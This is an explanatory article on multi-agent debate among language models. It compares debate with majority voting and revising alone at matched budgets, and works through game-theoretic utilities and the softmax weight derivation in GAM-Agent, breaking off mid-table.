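# Game-theoretic models of collaboration between language models: do explicit agent utilities and optimised weights improve on ordinary debate?

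## What is multi-agent debate, and what would a game add to it?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one, answer a question together. Each model or copy (an "agent") first answers alone, then reads what the others wrote and answers again. After one or more rounds of this, some rule turns the agents' answers into a single one. Researchers hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, and mostly try the method on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and exam questions.

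Most debate systems are heuristic protocols, whose designers chose the number of agents, the speaking order and the stopping rule because these seemed to work, rather than deriving them from a stated objective. To give the design a firmer basis, some researchers model the group as a mathematical game, where each agent has a utility to maximise and the group reaches equilibrium when no agent can raise its own utility by acting alone. Defining such a game is much easier than telling whether it improves the answers.

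### One debate from start to finish

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three agents this exam problem. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six face numbers add up to: 18, 13, 1001 or 31?

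In the first round the agents worked separately and chose 18, 1001 and 31. The right answer is 31. The sum of the corners factorises into (a+b)(c+d)(e+f), with one bracket for each pair of opposite faces. The only way to write 1001 as a product of three whole numbers above one is 7 × 11 × 13, and these factors add up to 31. In the second round each agent's prompt included the other two solutions and a request to update its response, taking them into account. All three then chose 31.

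A vote after the first round would have been a three-way tie, so the exchange helped here. It does not always correct a mistake immediately. In another of the paper's examples, two agents add up the gems in a treasure chest, and one gets 225 while the other gets the correct 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent adopts its number of rubies but makes a new mistake with the emeralds and gets 560. It reaches 595 in the next round. Du and colleagues also found that prompts which made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

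When the agents still disagree at the end, something has to settle the matter. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer. With $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ it is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if answer $k$ equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. Alternatively an integrator, a further model call, reads all the answers and writes the final one.

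Voting does not require debate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues proposed sampling many solutions from one model (40 per question in their main experiments) and keeping the most frequent answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this "self-consistency" method: different correct lines of thought lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The method fails on questions where most samples make the same mistake.

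Debate in its present form dates from May 2023, when Du and colleagues had equal agents revise their answers towards a common one. In the same month, Liang and colleagues had two debaters argue "tit for tat" before a judge model in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). The judge ends the debate when it finds a solution, or extracts one from the transcript if the rounds run out first.

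*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. Of the 97 designs that specify how the final answer is chosen, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% continue until all agents agree, 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments and only 5.2% use a weighted vote. In most of the 151 designs, every agent reads every other agent's full text, and who reads whom never changes. The reviewers conclude that the field adopted this pattern "by convention rather than systematic comparison".

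They also criticise studies for rarely reporting accuracy together with the computation used. The cube debate took six model calls, three in each round, and the later three were longer because their prompts contained other agents' solutions. It should therefore be compared with a vote over at least six independent answers, since a single answer is too weak a comparison. Such a test has a matched budget, meaning that every method may use the same number of calls or tokens.

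### The parts of a game

Du and colleagues remark in passing that debate "can be seen as a multi-agent game, where convergence is not guaranteed". Modelling debate as an actual game requires specifying the players, the strategies open to them, what each player knows, and the payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around these four elements. Each agent's payoffs come from a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers being better for that agent.

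Suppose two agents are working on the cube problem. Agent 1's working gives 18 and agent 2's gives 31. The designer awards an agent 2 points for reporting the answer its own working supports, and 3 points (an agreement term) for reporting the same answer as the other agent. In each cell below, agent 1's total comes first.

| | Agent 2 reports 18 | Agent 2 reports 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports 18 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
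| Agent 1 reports 31 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

A best response is the choice that earns an agent the most points, given what the others do. If agent 2 reports 31, agent 1 gets 2 points for staying with 18 and 3 for moving to 31, so moving is its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents reporting 31 is a Nash equilibrium because agent 1 would drop from 3 points to 2 by changing its answer, and agent 2 would drop from 5 to 0.

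Unfortunately, both agents reporting 18 is also an equilibrium. The points do not depend on the cube, so the equilibrium condition does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The result also depends on the size of the reward for agreement, which the designer chose. If that reward were 1 point instead of 3, each agent would do best by keeping its own answer whatever the other reported, and the only equilibrium would be permanent disagreement.

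A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A judge who gives the winning debater +1 and the loser −1 creates such a game. The game in the table is non-zero-sum because its cells total 8, 4, 0 and 8, so the agents can do well or badly together. Collaboration between models is normally non-zero-sum.

A best response is all or nothing. An option worth 3 beats an option worth 2 every time, and so would an option worth 2.01. Language models usually sample their output with some randomness, and a softer rule suits them better. Softmax turns scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

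$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

The sharpness $\beta$ controls how strongly softmax favours the highest score. When agent 1 chooses between options worth 3 and 2 points, softmax gives the better option a probability of 50% at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) connects the formula to games, since a player would follow it to maximise its payoff plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

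If every player chooses by softmax in response to the others' probabilities, the point where those probabilities stop changing is a quantal response equilibrium, which moves towards Nash play as $\beta$ grows. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the fitted sharpness $\beta$ by ten, so its value means little without the payoff scale.

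### Four jobs for a utility function

*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups research combining the two fields by whether it aims to test models with games, improve models with game theory, or forecast how models will affect markets and society. Game-based debate aims to improve models. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that current multi-agent systems "rely on heuristic implementations but lack strict mathematical formalization", so these systems could be made much more rigorous.

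An explicit utility could improve accuracy at the same budget, or achieve the same accuracy with a smaller budget. It could also yield a correct prediction about the group, or a guarantee, meaning a theorem whose assumptions the real system meets. Which of these benefits to look for depends on what the utility function is used for.

A game may only describe behaviour afterwards. The researcher observes the language models' choices and then looks for utilities that would make those choices likely. A fair test would compare how well the game and a description without utilities predict choices that were not used for fitting.

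Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, come close to this test. They let 100 copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite pass answers to one another, fitted a softmax choice model to the first 150 interactions and forecast the share of agents holding the true answer. The forecast from the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the observed share. Plain frequency estimates, put into the same equations, reached 0.93. The utilities did slightly better on a second measure of error, but by much less than the variation between runs. They also allowed the researchers to prove a theorem on when the network settles, so the gain, if any, was analytical.

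Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied 1,855 game interactions among seven models and found that a simple propensity fitted to each model, such as how often it bluffs, predicted unseen choices at least as well as every Nash or quantal response equilibrium they tried. Their figures come from a corrected release, issued after they discovered that software had replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves.

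Softmax does fit models' choices in some cases. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), models see the colour of a ball and guess which of two boxes it came from. Their answers follow the softmax curve, but the task involves no opponent.

Explaining a known result is easier still. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models tended to cooperate where theory predicted a Nash equilibrium, and offers a framework that explains the cooperation. The framework would be more convincing if it predicted behaviour in a new game. There is reason to doubt that it would, because *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models' choices changed with the game, the model and the framing of the prompt.

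Setting influence weights is an engineering problem that doesn't depend on whether the models really have utilities. The designer uses a formula to decide how much influence each agent gets. *GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a softmax to turn uncertainty scores into shares of influence. A designer can test whether the weights help by keeping the agents and their answers fixed, replacing the weights with equal ones and comparing the number of right answers. The room for improvement can be small. If three agents split two against one in a weighted vote, the weights change the outcome only when the lone agent holds more than half of the total weight, and the change helps only if that agent is right.

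A game can also select among answers at run time. The program treats candidate answers as moves, computes an equilibrium and outputs the answer that the equilibrium favours. This is rare in debate, though Motger and colleagues mention one system that settles on a Nash equilibrium in negotiations between agents with different cultural backgrounds. The method should be compared with a vote and a judge, using the same candidates and the same amount of computation. It could realistically need less computation, because once the candidates have scores, finding the equilibrium takes only arithmetic and no further rounds of discussion.

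Finally, the utility can serve as a reward for training the models themselves. Hao and colleagues describe MAC-SPGG, a system in which agents take turns in a public-goods game, where everyone benefits from each contribution but only the contributor gives something up to make it. They prove that suitably tuned rewards make universal cooperation an equilibrium at every stage.

To test whether a system of this kind improves accuracy, one can train the same models on the same data with a plain reward for correct answers and compare the results. A separate test of whether the theoretical guarantee applies is to check that the trained agents play the equilibrium, because the theorem assumes players who maximise their reward and training only pushes models towards doing so. Some reward terms cannot improve the final optimum. The survey gives the example of potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus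 for progress between steps. This can speed up learning but leaves the best joint behaviour unchanged, so any benefit would be that the models need less training.

A utility function can predict a model's choices without predicting how well the model will work for the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as rival policies, and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judge models that did not see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8% of its comparisons in the same kind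 of test.

The utilities described the models' choices very well, but offering them as incentives had no measurable effect. This counts against assuming that announcing payoffs to models will improve their answers just because they choose as if they had utilities. It does not count against training rewards, which work by changing the model's parameters and do not depend on a promise in the prompt.

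## How much of debate's gain remains when it is compared with a vote?

Usually, very little of debate's gain remains when it is compared with a vote. Debate often beats a single answer from the same model, but most of that gain comes from having several answers, and a majority vote gets it without any discussion. A game-theoretic method that improves debate could therefore still do worse than a vote. To be worth using, such a method has to beat both a vote over independent answers and agents that revise their work alone, each with the same budget.

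### A vote against three kinds of debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared three kinds of debate with a vote, using five copies of a small model. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school word problems (GSM8K), medical exams, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the first kind of debate, every agent read every other agent's latest answer. In the second, each agent read only some of the others' answers, and in the third, a central agent combined the answers in each round. The vote used only the five initial answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

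| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Majority vote | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Debate, each agent reads some others, 2 rounds | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.51 | 60.94 |

Voting did better than debate with both models, even though it takes five calls per question, compared with 15 for two rounds of full debate. After five rounds of full debate, Qwen did worse than a single agent.

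With Qwen, most of debate's shortfall against voting comes from calculation. Voting scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for two rounds of full debate, and 94.0% on GSM8K, against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks together, debate led by 1.3 points. With Llama, voting led by 1.4 points on the same five, so the two methods are roughly tied on tasks other than calculation.

Voting and debate also scored close to each other with larger models. Qwen2.5-32B got 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and at best 94.0% with debate. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within about a point of voting on all four benchmarks tried.

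Whether debate or a vote scores higher can depend on how a program finds the final answer in an agent's text. Under the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate work, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with their answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from making answers easier for the program to find.

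### Why the average agent need not improve

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as positive numbers, one for each possible answer, that act as tallies of evidence. If the right answer has a tally of $a$ and all the tallies add up to $A$, the agent's belief in the right answer is $p = a/A$. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution shaped by the tallies, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer, so its overall chance of being correct is $p$.

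In each round of debate the agent reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each. If $c$ of them are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{a + c}{A + n}.$$

Now suppose that the agents it reads have an average belief of $p$ as well. The expected number of right answers among them is $np$. Since $a = pA$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

The expected belief after a round of debate equals the belief before it, which makes the belief a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. An individual debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

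For example, suppose three identical agents all read each other. Each starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighting the new beliefs by their probabilities gives exactly 60% again.

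The theorem concerns the average agent, so it doesn't directly establish how accurate a vote after the debate will be. In this example, a vote on the three initial answers is right 64.8% of the time. If the agents debate for one round and then vote, the figure falls slightly to 64.2%, because they have all read the same answers and now tend to be wrong together. That debate takes six calls, and a vote over six independent answers, with ties broken at random, is right 68.3% of the time.

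Choi and colleagues prove that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it by vote, even when each agent is usually wrong. However, with four options and a lead of 20 percentage points for the right answer, their general guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 agents.

### When the martingale fails

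The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of those it reads. This is true if identical agents all read each other, but it can fail if three agents are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours. Perhaps more importantly, the agents in the model count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so a correct solution is no more persuasive than an incorrect one.

Real agents can check each other's working. In the cube problem, the three agents started with three different answers and all moved to the right one. Under the counting model, the expected share of right answers would have stayed at a third. One debate can't establish an average, but a correct factorisation is easy to verify, which gives the right answer an advantage that the model leaves out.

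The measurements fit the theorem only in part. Choi and colleagues reran individual rounds on formal logic and found that the agents' mean accuracy moved by less than 2.5 points, as a martingale would suggest. They also report that accuracy barely changed from round to round on most benchmarks. But those figures start at round 1, so they leave out any change from the initial answers, which the paper numbers as round 0. Single Qwen agents got 81.4% on arithmetic, while the mean for round 1 is 54.0%. On formal logic, Qwen's mean fell from 49.4% to 40.5% by round 5. For this model, debate seems to lower accuracy on these tasks, whereas a martingale would leave it unchanged on average.

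A small bias towards the truth would be enough to make debate useful. Suppose that in the three-agent example each right answer adds 2 to its tally, because its argument is more convincing, and each wrong answer adds 1. The average belief then rises from 60% to 66.3%, and a vote after the debate is right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for six independent answers.

Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version of this bias, in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate rose to 82.9%. Nobody can use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead of the right one, two rounds of debate scored about 76.3%, roughly the same as voting alone.

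*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside another group's theorem, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. That theorem assumes that agents treat each other's answers as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other, so the question is which assumptions real models come closer to meeting.

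### Equal numbers of answers

Choi and colleagues gave debate more model calls than the vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave each method nine calls, comparing three agents that answered in three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. They used 23 open models, including some from Google's Gemma 4 family.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
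| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The vote did better on common sense, which is the only statistically clear difference. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total as the vote because the agents reread each other's work.

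Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In a separate trial with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. So discussion can correct mistakes, but using the same number of calls to generate more independent answers works at least as well.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, instead gave each method the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. They compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate in which two agents criticised each other before a moderator decided. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, where an answer requires combining several facts from a text.

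Debate was the best method in only one of four cases, Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, where it beat the vote by 43.7% to 40.3%. It got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right, a net gain of ten out of 300. With Ministral-3-8B on the same questions, the vote led by two percentage points. On GSM8K, the vote beat debate by 83.3% to 60.7% with Llama. With Ministral, debate beat the vote by 79.3% to 74.7%, but a single answer scored 90.7%.

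Even debate's one win is hard to credit to discussion. Llama's debates on MuSiQue typically generated 518 tokens and its votes only 26, so debate may have won because the agents wrote out more reasoning. Debate fixed 16 questions and spoiled two when the three votes all differed, but fixed 17 and spoiled 18 when all three agreed. It is therefore fairly safe when there is no majority to lose, but looking for disagreement would miss most of the questions that need debate.

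The best evidence for debate at an equal budget comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*. They split debate's gain over a vote into three parts:

$$G = HR + MI - VL.$$

Here $H$ is the share of questions where at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote misses it, and $R$ is the fraction of these that debate recovers. $M$ is the share where no agent starts with the right answer, and $I$ is the fraction of these that debate solves. $V$ is the share that the vote gets right, and $L$ is the fraction of these that debate gets wrong. When $V$ is large, the vote leaves few wrong answers for debate to correct, so even a small $L$ can cancel the gain.

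Zhao and colleagues found almost no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B and a steady gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. With the same computation budget, the newer model averaged 74.8% with four debating agents and 71.6% with a vote over 20 answers. But most of the difference comes from 60 questions on moral disputes, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven question sets, debate led by an average of only 0.8 points. Newer models may well be better at recognising a correct argument, but this result is too narrow to establish that.

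### Reading others or just trying again?

Debate gives each agent both another attempt and other agents' work to read. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effects of these two things. Ten copies of a model answered in three rounds and then voted. In one condition the agents debated, in another each saw only its own previous answer, and in a noise condition they were given reasoning about unrelated problems. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into school word problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam subjects.

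| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
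| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are too small to be sure of. It also used far fewer tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 5,396 tokens per problem when revising alone and 18,240 when debating. In a check with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, revising alone scored 63.0% and debate scored 58.6%. Qwen also did better on GSM-Hard when it read reasoning about unrelated problems than when it debated. The unrelated reasoning was coherent, so it may have included useful methods of calculation, but the relevant reasoning should have helped more.

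Without the solo condition, Qwen's debate would have looked very successful, because it more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer. It would also have beaten a vote on the initial answers, which could not have scored above 39.7% because at least one of the ten agents started with the right answer on only that share of the problems. The agents did benefit from revising, perhaps because the initial prompt limited them to four lines of working, but they didn't need each other to do it.

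On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had the right answer before reading the others' answers abandoned it 70% of the time. The agents solved 100 cases by revising alone that they failed by debating. In 56 of these, most agents in the debate had started with the right answer, so a vote before the discussion would have solved them.

Technical limits can exaggerate these failures. When Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed only 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, Ministral scored 40.7% by debating and 67.0% by revising alone. Long discussions led to long answers, and most reached the limit before stating a result. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were 62.0% and 65.3%. Similarly, some of Ferreira and colleagues' debates outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. After this was fixed, debate tied instead of trailing by 1.8 points.

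### Logic puzzles, where debate helped

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much larger gains. Their puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who can do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. With four characters, debate raised the group's accuracy from 17.3% to 69.3%. With eight, it raised accuracy from 3.3% to 36.0%.

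The average agent also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles, so the final vote cannot explain the gain. In the counting model, by contrast, the average agent does not improve. One likely reason for the difference is that these puzzles are easier to check than to solve. An agent can check a proposed set of roles against the statements for contradictions, which gives correct solutions the kind of advantage that debate needs.

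Wu and colleagues tried to measure this by having another model rate the arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while the rate for those that behaved irrationally was usually below 55%. However, the researchers gave the rating model the solution to each puzzle, so it may have rated arguments as sounder when they led to the right answer.

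Low starting accuracy also left room for improvement, but it can't be the whole explanation. Single agents also started low on GSM-Hard, at about 20% to 26%, and debate there did no better than revising alone. The initial group score was also an unusually weak baseline, at about half the accuracy of the average agent. This is probably because the program voted on each character separately, so it could produce a set of roles that no agent had proposed. A vote on complete solutions might have given a higher initial score.

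Many of the teams also mixed strong and weak models. The default team combined GPT-5-nano with two weaker models, so the average could rise if the weaker agents copied the strongest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 mixed teams on other tasks and found that debate scored about one point lower than a vote over the same number of answers from the same models.

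The biggest weakness of the puzzle study is that its baseline used far fewer model calls than the debate. Wu and colleagues compared the debate's result with the agents' initial answers, which took three calls. In the debate, every agent argued its case about each character and then wrote a new solution to the whole puzzle. Counting their initial and final answers, three agents made 30 calls on a four-character puzzle and 54 on an eight-character one, and GPT-5 settled any remaining ties. Giving the strongest agent the same number of calls to work alone would show how much of the improvement came from debating.

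## How does a utility function for each agent become a set of softmax weights?

Whereas a majority vote gives every agent the same influence, GAM-Agent (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives more to agents that seem sure of their answers. It defines a utility function for each agent, then finds the weights that maximise the sum of these utilities plus a bonus for spreading influence across the agents. These weights take the form of a softmax. In practice, however, GAM-Agent drops the part of the utility that rewards agreement, so the weights it uses depend only on the agents' uncertainty.

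### From a picture to an answer

GAM-Agent answers questions about images and videos. Its three experts are copies of one vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) with different prompts. One lists the objects, another describes the scene, and the third transcribes any text. Each expert $i$ writes a response $R_i$, and the program gives it an uncertainty score $U_i$, which should run from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure).

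If the program has access to the model's token probabilities, it scores every token in the response and takes the average. A token's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-(p_1-p_2)\bigr),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities and $H = -\sum_x p_x \log p_x$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the score is 0.26. If it gives each of them 50%, the score is 0.85. Nothing in the formula keeps the score below 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens would score 2.8.

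GPT-4o's interface did not supply these probabilities, so for that model GAM-Agent counts hedging words such as "might" and "possibly". It weights them by strength, divides the total by the length of the response to get a density $\rho$, and sets $U = 1/(1+e^{-(\rho-0.3)})$. A response with no hedging words scores 0.43. If one word in ten is a hedge with a weight of 1, the score only rises to 0.45, so the experts' scores are likely to be close together.

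The program turns the scores into influence weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta U_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta U_j}}, \qquad \beta = 1.5.$$

An integrator then writes a provisional answer from the image, the question and the three responses. The program also computes the group's weighted average uncertainty, $U_{\text{sys}} = \sum_i w_iU_i$, and a score for how much the experts' claims conflict. For most models on image tasks, a debate starts if the average uncertainty exceeds 0.45 or the conflict score exceeds 0.55.

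In each round of debate, GAM-Agent picks out the disputed claims and the experts defend their views with evidence from the image. Three critics check the current answer for factual errors, omissions and bad logic. The program then updates the weights, and the integrator writes a new answer. Only the experts have utility functions and weights, although Zhang and colleagues describe a game between experts and critics.

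The debate ends when the average uncertainty falls below 0.15, when it changes by less than 0.01 between rounds, or after three rounds. On logic questions, three rounds lowered the average uncertainty for Qwen2.5VL-72B only from 0.64 to 0.54. In another test, which allowed ten rounds, most debates fell below 0.15, and debates averaged between 2.1 and 2.6 rounds. These results are hard to reconcile unless the logic questions were unusually difficult.

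### Adding up the utilities

Zhang and colleagues give expert $i$ the utility

$$u_i = w_i(1-U_i) + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,\mathrm{Sim}(R_i,R_j) - \gamma\sum_k w_kU_k.$$

The first part rewards an agent for being confident and influential. The agreement term, with strength $\lambda$, rewards it for resembling other influential agents. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two responses are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and a program could compute it by comparing their claims or numerical representations of their text. The last part, with strength $\gamma$, penalises every agent when the group as a whole is uncertain.

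Suppose three agents have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Agents 2 and 3 wrote similar responses (similarity 0.9), and agent 1's response is unlike both (0.1). Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The table shows the utilities when a single agent has all the influence.

| | Agent 1 has all the weight | Agent 2 has all the weight | Agent 3 has all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's utility | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
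| Agent 2's utility | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Agent 3's utility | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.94 | 1.35 | 0.96 |

For instance, if agent 3 has all the weight, agent 2 gains 0.9 for resembling it and loses 0.08 to a penalty, so its utility is 0.82. Agent 1 does best when it has all the weight itself, but agents 2 and 3 each do best when the other has it, because they gain more from resembling an influential agent than from being influential.

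GAM-Agent settles this conflict by maximising the total. When we add up the utilities of $N$ agents, the confidence parts come to $1-\sum_k w_kU_k$, because the weights add up to 1. The penalty appears $N$ times. In the agreement terms, agent $k$'s weight appears once for each other agent, multiplied by that agent's similarity to $k$. Collecting everything that multiplies $w_k$ gives

$$\sum_i u_i = 1 + \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Score}_k,$$

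$$\mathrm{Score}_k = -(1+\gamma N)\,U_k + \lambda\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Sim}(R_k,R_j).$$

An agent therefore scores well if it is sure and the others resemble it. In the example, the scores are −0.06, 0.35 and −0.04, each 1 less than the total at the bottom of its column.

### Adding entropy

Apart from the constant 1, the total utility is a weighted average of the scores, and an average can't exceed its highest member. The best weights would therefore give everything to agent 2. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues add the entropy of the weights to the objective:

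$$\max_w \left[\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Score}_k - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k w_k\log w_k\right].$$

This entropy is zero when one agent has all the weight and highest when all agents have equal weights. A larger $\eta$ makes the entropy count less relative to the scores, so $\eta$ plays the same role as the sharpness $\beta$.

At the best weights, moving a tiny amount of influence from one agent to another must gain nothing. The derivative of the objective with respect to each weight must therefore equal the same number $\mu$:

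$$\mathrm{Score}_k - \frac{1}{\eta}(\log w_k + 1) = \mu.$$

Solving for $w_k$ gives $e^{\eta\,\mathrm{Score}_k}$ times a factor that is the same for every agent. Since the weights must add up to 1, that factor has to be one over the sum of the exponentials:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\eta\,\mathrm{Score}_k}}{\sum_m e^{\eta\,\mathrm{Score}_m}}.$$

With $\eta = 1.5$, the example's weights are about 0.26, 0.48 and 0.27. They give the agents a total utility of 1.14, compared with 1.35 if agent 2 had all the influence. The total is lower because the "optimal" weights maximise total utility plus a bonus for spreading influence, which is not part of any agent's utility.

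Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, explain that a best choice can be ambiguous when options tie, whereas the softmax choice produced by the entropy bonus is unique and changes smoothly with the values. Without the bonus, a tiny change in one agent's uncertainty could move all the influence from one agent to another.

The weights take the softmax form because the designers chose entropy to spread influence across the agents. If they had subtracted $\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_k w_k^2$ instead, which also penalises concentration, the same scores would give weights of about 0.12, 0.73 and 0.15. The utility functions don't determine which penalty to use.

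### The rule that GAM-Agent runs

The weights that GAM-Agent computes are proportional to $e^{-\beta U_i}$, with no agreement term. Zhang and colleagues get from the full rule to this one by setting both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to zero. In fact only $\lambda$ has to be zero. Without the agreement term, the full rule becomes

$$w_k \propto e^{-\eta(1+N\gamma)U_k},$$

which is the simple rule with $\beta = \eta(1+N\gamma)$. The penalty for group uncertainty thus does nothing except make the weights sharper. With three agents and $\gamma = 0.1$, it multiplies the sharpness by 1.3, and with ten agents it would double it. The published settings include a value for $\beta$ but none for $\lambda$ or $\gamma$.

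The derivation of the simple rule contains a sign error. Equation 32, the objective for the full rule, correctly subtracts $\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k w_k\log w_k$, but Equation 37, the objective for the simple rule, adds $\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\log w_i$. This sum is the negative of the entropy, so adding it favours concentrated weights, and the printed objective is largest when the surest agent has all the weight. Setting the derivatives equal gives the minimum instead, where the least certain agent has the most weight.

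The sign in equation 37 is evidently a slip, since the accompanying text describes maximising "score + entropy". The published rule follows once the sign is corrected. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) has the same slip in the statement of a theorem but uses the right sign in the proof.

Leaving out the agreement term matters much more than the sign. Here are the weights that the two rules give in the example:

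| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
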